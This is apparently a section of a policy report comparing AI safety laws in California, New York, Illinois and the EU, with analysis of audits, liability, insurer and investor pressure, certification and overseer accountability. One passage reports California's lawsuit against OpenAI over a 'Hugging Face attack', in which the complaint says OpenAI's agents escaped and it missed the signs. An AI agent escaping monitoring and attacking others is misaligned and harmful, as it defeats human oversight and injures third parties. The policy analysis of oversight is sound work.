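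The laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish nearly the same information. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new model, the developer must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

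That last requirement is useful because customers no longer have to guess what a developer's silence on the question means, and a named evaluator can contradict a false answer. Outsiders would find it much harder to contradict a developer's statement that its safeguards are adequate. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can.

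| | California | New York | Illinois | EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Developer publishes | Framework and model reports | Framework and model reports | Framework, model reports and redacted audit | Summary of training data, and some safety summaries under a voluntary code |
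| Independent assessment | Not required | Not required | Annual audit | Outside evaluation under the voluntary code, with exceptions |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state office | Attorney general, with the emergency agency | AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
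| Money for enforcement | No appropriation in the law | Charge on large developers | Charge on large developers | General EU budget |

California created these duties without funding their enforcement. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the state's justice department expected to need eight staff, costing $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards, and said it couldn't absorb the cost. The estimate seems to predate an amendment that sent incident reports to the emergency office, so the department may need less. But the amendment didn't provide money for the emergency office to do this work.

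New York and Illinois avoided this mistake. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services and requires large developers to share its full operating cost. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither California's law nor earlier versions of New York's bill had such a charge. It is a small levy of the kind discussed earlier. If six developers shared a $2 million office equally, each would pay about $333,000, less than 0.1% of the $500 million in revenue that brings a developer under the law. But the charge pays for administering the law, not for a programme of model testing.

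The EU relies more on confidential documents. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give the AI Office technical documentation on request, and developers of the most capable models must also test them and reduce serious risks. The voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Under the code, developers send the Office detailed safety reports and publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce a risk. The few dozen people who supervise these models therefore have to do much of the reading that academics, journalists and rival developers might do if the reports were public.

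The code also calls for independent outside evaluations, with an exception for developers that have searched properly and can't find a qualified evaluator. The exception is reasonable, but it means that a shortage of evaluators weakens the rule meant to create demand for them. Paying to train evaluators would therefore add capacity and make the exception harder to claim.

The AI Office has outside help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which began work on 1 June 2026, according to TNW (2026). If the panel warns that a model presents a concrete risk across the EU, its alert activates the European Commission's investigative powers.

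### Illinois and the duty to buy an audit

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required outside audits, and New York's legislators removed an audit requirement from their bill. Illinois kept its requirement, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the state as the first to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from having companies document how they manage risk to having them show that their processes work as intended.

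Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The payment can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The ban on financial interests would stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, which has invested in it, but not from auditing OpenAI.

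Guaranteed yearly demand for audits should help evaluators that now depend on donors. Suppose seven developers come under the act and each audit takes six people four months. The audits would occupy the equivalent of 14 people all year and, at IFP's figure of $350,000 per person, cost $4.9 million, a useful income for a young profession. But if those 14 people would otherwise have been testing models for dangerous abilities, the law would partly replace one kind of oversight with another.

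The audit checks whether a developer has met the act's requirements, which include following its own framework. It doesn't have to establish that a model is safe. A developer can therefore make its audits easier to pass by promising less. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for three months but tests one for only two, while another promises to test for two weeks and does so. The first would fail that part of the audit and might owe a fine, although it did four times as much testing. The law makes weaker promises visible, because a developer has to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days.

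Hadfield, who proposed regulatory markets, makes a related criticism in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She argues that the three state laws leave developers "grading their own homework", and that outsiders should test the products themselves. The criticism is less fair to Illinois, where an outsider assesses the developer, although the developer still writes much of the framework it is assessed against. A minimum standard for the framework, such as a list of dangers that every developer must test for, would partly fix this without a new licensing system.

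The developer can redact the copy of the audit it publishes. The engrossed text also allows redactions in the copy that state officials may request, which is another weakness but one that is easier to repair. Officials who enforce the law should see the whole report, since they already have a duty to protect confidential material.

### Human overseers in European organisations

Most of these rules concern developers, but the EU's AI Act also puts a duty on deployers. An organisation that uses a "high-risk" AI system, for example to select job applicants or decide who gets credit, must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This addresses the danger that Gaube and colleagues describe, in which a reviewer is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the power to do it.

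The duty doesn't yet apply because the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed it, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. Under the new timetable in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the obligations for uses such as hiring and credit begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The obligations for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys, begin in 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

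No public money comes with the duty, so deployers will have to pay for the overseers themselves. How much they pay will depend on what counts as oversight. A bank that uses AI for 100,000 credit decisions a year would need about five full-time reviewers to spend five minutes on each decision, but only one half-time reviewer to spend 30 seconds on each. The act sets no minimum time per decision, and the bank might reasonably review only the difficult ones. But it could also formally comply by assigning a well-trained person who approves almost everything.

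Regulators could detect this by slipping known errors into the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch. A reviewer who catches two out of 50 provides little oversight, even if oversight is their official job. The delay gives regulators time to develop such tests, but it also gives deployers a reason to put off hiring and training.

### How liability pays for checks

A law can create demand for oversight without specifying any tests, by making a developer pay for the harm it causes. The developer then gains from a check that prevents harm, by roughly this amount:

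fall in the chance of harm × chance that victims prove their case × harm or the developer's assets, whichever is smaller

The last part matters because a company can't pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment-proof" problem. The table applies the formula to three invented checks for a developer with $10 billion in assets. Each check costs $20 million and is worth $50 million to society.

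| Harm | Fall in yearly chance | Chance of proof | Worth to the developer | Does it buy the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn from faulty advice | 5 percentage points | 80% | $40m | Yes |
| $1bn from fraud by criminals using the model | 5 percentage points | 20% | $10m | No |
| $100bn catastrophe | 0.05 percentage points | 80% | $4m | No |

Liability works best for moderate harms with a clear cause. A claim is harder to prove when nobody kept records of what the model did. Transparency rules can help by requiring developers to preserve logs and test results, which makes it easier for victims to show what went wrong.

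Industrial pollution provides good evidence that liability changes spending on safety. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold some parent companies liable for cleaning up after their subsidiaries. The economists Pat Akey and Ian Appel found that the affected subsidiaries' toxic emissions then rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because the companies invested less in controlling pollution rather than because they produced more. An AI company could likewise put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. Compulsory insurance would limit that tactic, at least for harms small enough to insure.

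#### The case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit shows that general laws can create accountability where a specialised one doesn't. The state's AI law didn't cover the Hugging Face attack, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, now calls that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The attorney general instead sued under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) justifies the suit by arguing that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. This follows the principle that those who cause a risk should pay to control it.

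The fines could be trivial or enormous, depending on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI, if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, but $5 billion if it counted one violation for each of a million misled users. California courts have some discretion over how to count, so a developer can't easily work out in advance how much it is worth spending on safety. The state also wants court orders, which could matter more than the fines because they might directly require better safeguards.

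The lawsuit could also affect how closely developers watch their own models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. That argument might encourage some developers to learn less about their models' dangers. But the complaint also faults OpenAI for missing signs that its agents had escaped, and for learning of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. If courts penalise developers as heavily for failing to monitor as for failing to act on what monitoring finds, developers will not be able to defend themselves by saying they didn't know.

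### Pressure from insurers, buyers and investors

Companies that do business with developers can also impose consequences. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurers, auditors, large customers and investors could all reward safer developers if they had comparable information. They therefore treat standardised disclosure as the basis for these incentives, and suggest reporting on incidents, error rates and computing power use, among other things. They don't claim that markets alone can protect the public.

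Their argument uses a standard formula for the value of a risky investment:

risk-adjusted value = expected return − (risk aversion × uncertainty of the return)

Suppose a hospital expects an AI system to bring it $10 million, with a standard deviation (a measure of uncertainty) of $8 million. If the hospital's risk aversion is 0.5, it values the system at 10 − 0.5 × 8 = $6 million. If better disclosure halves the standard deviation and leaves the expected return unchanged, the value rises to $8 million. The hospital would then pay up to $2 million more, so the developer has a reason to disclose and to pay an auditor the hospital trusts.

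Tomei and colleagues also recognize that poor information can make people too bold. In one of their equations, missing information can either raise or lower investors' risk aversion. If it raises risk aversion from 0.5 to about 0.8, an investment like the hospital's is worth only $3.4 million to them, and the developer gains by disclosing. If excitement about AI lowers risk aversion to about 0.3, the investment is worth $7.6 million, and honest disclosure would reduce that to $6 million. Developers will therefore volunteer the least information when investors are most excited, which is when it would do the most good. This is a strong argument for compulsory disclosure, even for people who generally trust markets.

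The paper's historical examples are less convincing. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP's market value fell by $105 billion, and investors demanded fuller disclosure of its risks. Zoom hired outside security firms after it came under scrutiny for weak encryption. In both cases, the pressure came after people had discovered the problem, when it could help prevent a recurrence but not the original failure.

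In *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) propose using the existing disclosure rules for companies listed on American stock markets. These companies must report anything "material", meaning important to investors, and Strauss and O'Reilly want regulators to specify which AI incidents qualify. They complained that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed less than listed companies because they were private. The gap has narrowed since Anthropic made a securities filing in November 2026.

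Securities rules have the advantage of an experienced regulator and real penalties for fraud. But investors care about harm to the public mainly if the company may have to pay for it or lose customers over it. If a developer could cause $100 billion of damage without ever facing a lawsuit, its shareholders might have little reason to ask about the danger. Disclosure to investors therefore protects the public best when liability is strong.

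### Does certification let developers shed responsibility?

If public money pays for tests, or if a certificate protects a developer in court, the developer may take less responsibility for safety. It could run fewer tests of its own before sending a model to a government institute and, after an accident, tell the victims that the institute had found nothing wrong.

The legal part of this worry depends on how much protection a certificate gives. In the example of faulty advice, a check that cost $20 million was worth $40 million to the developer because it faced an 80% chance of losing in court. If a certificate gave complete immunity, the check would be worth nothing to a certified developer. If the certificate instead cut the chance of losing to 60%, the check would be worth $30 million, and the developer would still buy it. A modest advantage in court can therefore encourage certification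 without removing the reason to be careful.

The new state laws mostly take this approach or a stricter one. The New York and Illinois texts preserve duties and remedies under other laws, so a developer that publishes every required document can still be sued. New York also confirms that a developer may argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. This argument is fair when a criminal has deliberately bypassed good safeguards, but developers will probably use it more widely.

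Other industries suggest that certifying a product doesn't usually excuse the company that made it. The Federal Aviation Administration had certified Boeing's 737 MAX before the two crashes, but in 2021 Boeing still agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the agency. Medical devices are a partial exception. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that full government approval of the riskiest devices blocks many lawsuits by injured patients under state law. Defenders of that rule say juries shouldn't second-guess expert regulators. This is reasonable if the regulator has seen all the evidence, but AI evaluators often haven't seen all of it.

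When a company can't pay for the harm it causes, victims may sue its certifier. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone to hundreds of thousands of women. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system, but it announced its inspections in advance and PIP hid the evidence. PIP went bankrupt and its founder went to prison. PIP was still responsible for the harm, but it couldn't pay the victims, so thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland. A Paris appeal court found the certifier negligent in 2021.

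The same could happen with a small AI developer. A certifier that may have to compensate victims will want surprise inspections and full access, which helps oversight, but it may also refuse to certify the riskiest models at any price. Requiring developers to carry insurance or set aside money would protect victims without making the certifier bear the whole cost.

A government can reduce the non-legal part of the problem by describing its tests carefully. It could report that its testers "tried for two weeks to get past the model's safeguards and failed", which is a much weaker claim than calling the model "approved". It could also refuse to test a model until the developer has handed over its own test results, so that public testers check the developer's work instead of replacing it.

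### Who holds the overseers to account?

The people who oversee AI can also be careless, biased or too close to the companies. The Illinois act requires the lead auditor to sign the audit, and the report must name the staff involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. This gives auditors a personal reason to be careful. But the engrossed text imposes fines only on developers and assigns no one to inspect the auditors. An auditor who signs a lenient report mainly risks a damaged reputation and ordinary lawsuits.

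In New York and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for the fines, and neither law gives private citizens a right to sue over a violation. This protects developers from many weak lawsuits, but the duties may go unenforced if an attorney general lacks staff or doesn't want to upset a large employer. New York's office must report to legislators every year from 2028, and the Illinois agency from 2029. Both reports must cover incidents, but neither need explain how the overseers dealt with them. Legislators could fix that by asking how many safety reports the staff had read, how many claims in them they had checked, and what they did when a claim was false.

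Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. Since *Trust but Verify* was written, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. The report discloses these moves. People who have worked for both developers and their overseers may also do a better job. A public register of such moves would let outsiders look for a pattern, such as officials who go easy on a developer shortly before joining it.

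Overseers can also be too strict. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model, citing national security. Hadfield wrote a few days later that the government had shown almost none of its evidence and that Anthropic disputed the danger. An unnecessary ban deprives customers of a useful product and makes developers less willing to share worrying results. Secrecy may be justified when the evidence would help an attacker, but the government could still show it to the developer in confidence and let a judge with a security clearance review the order within weeks.
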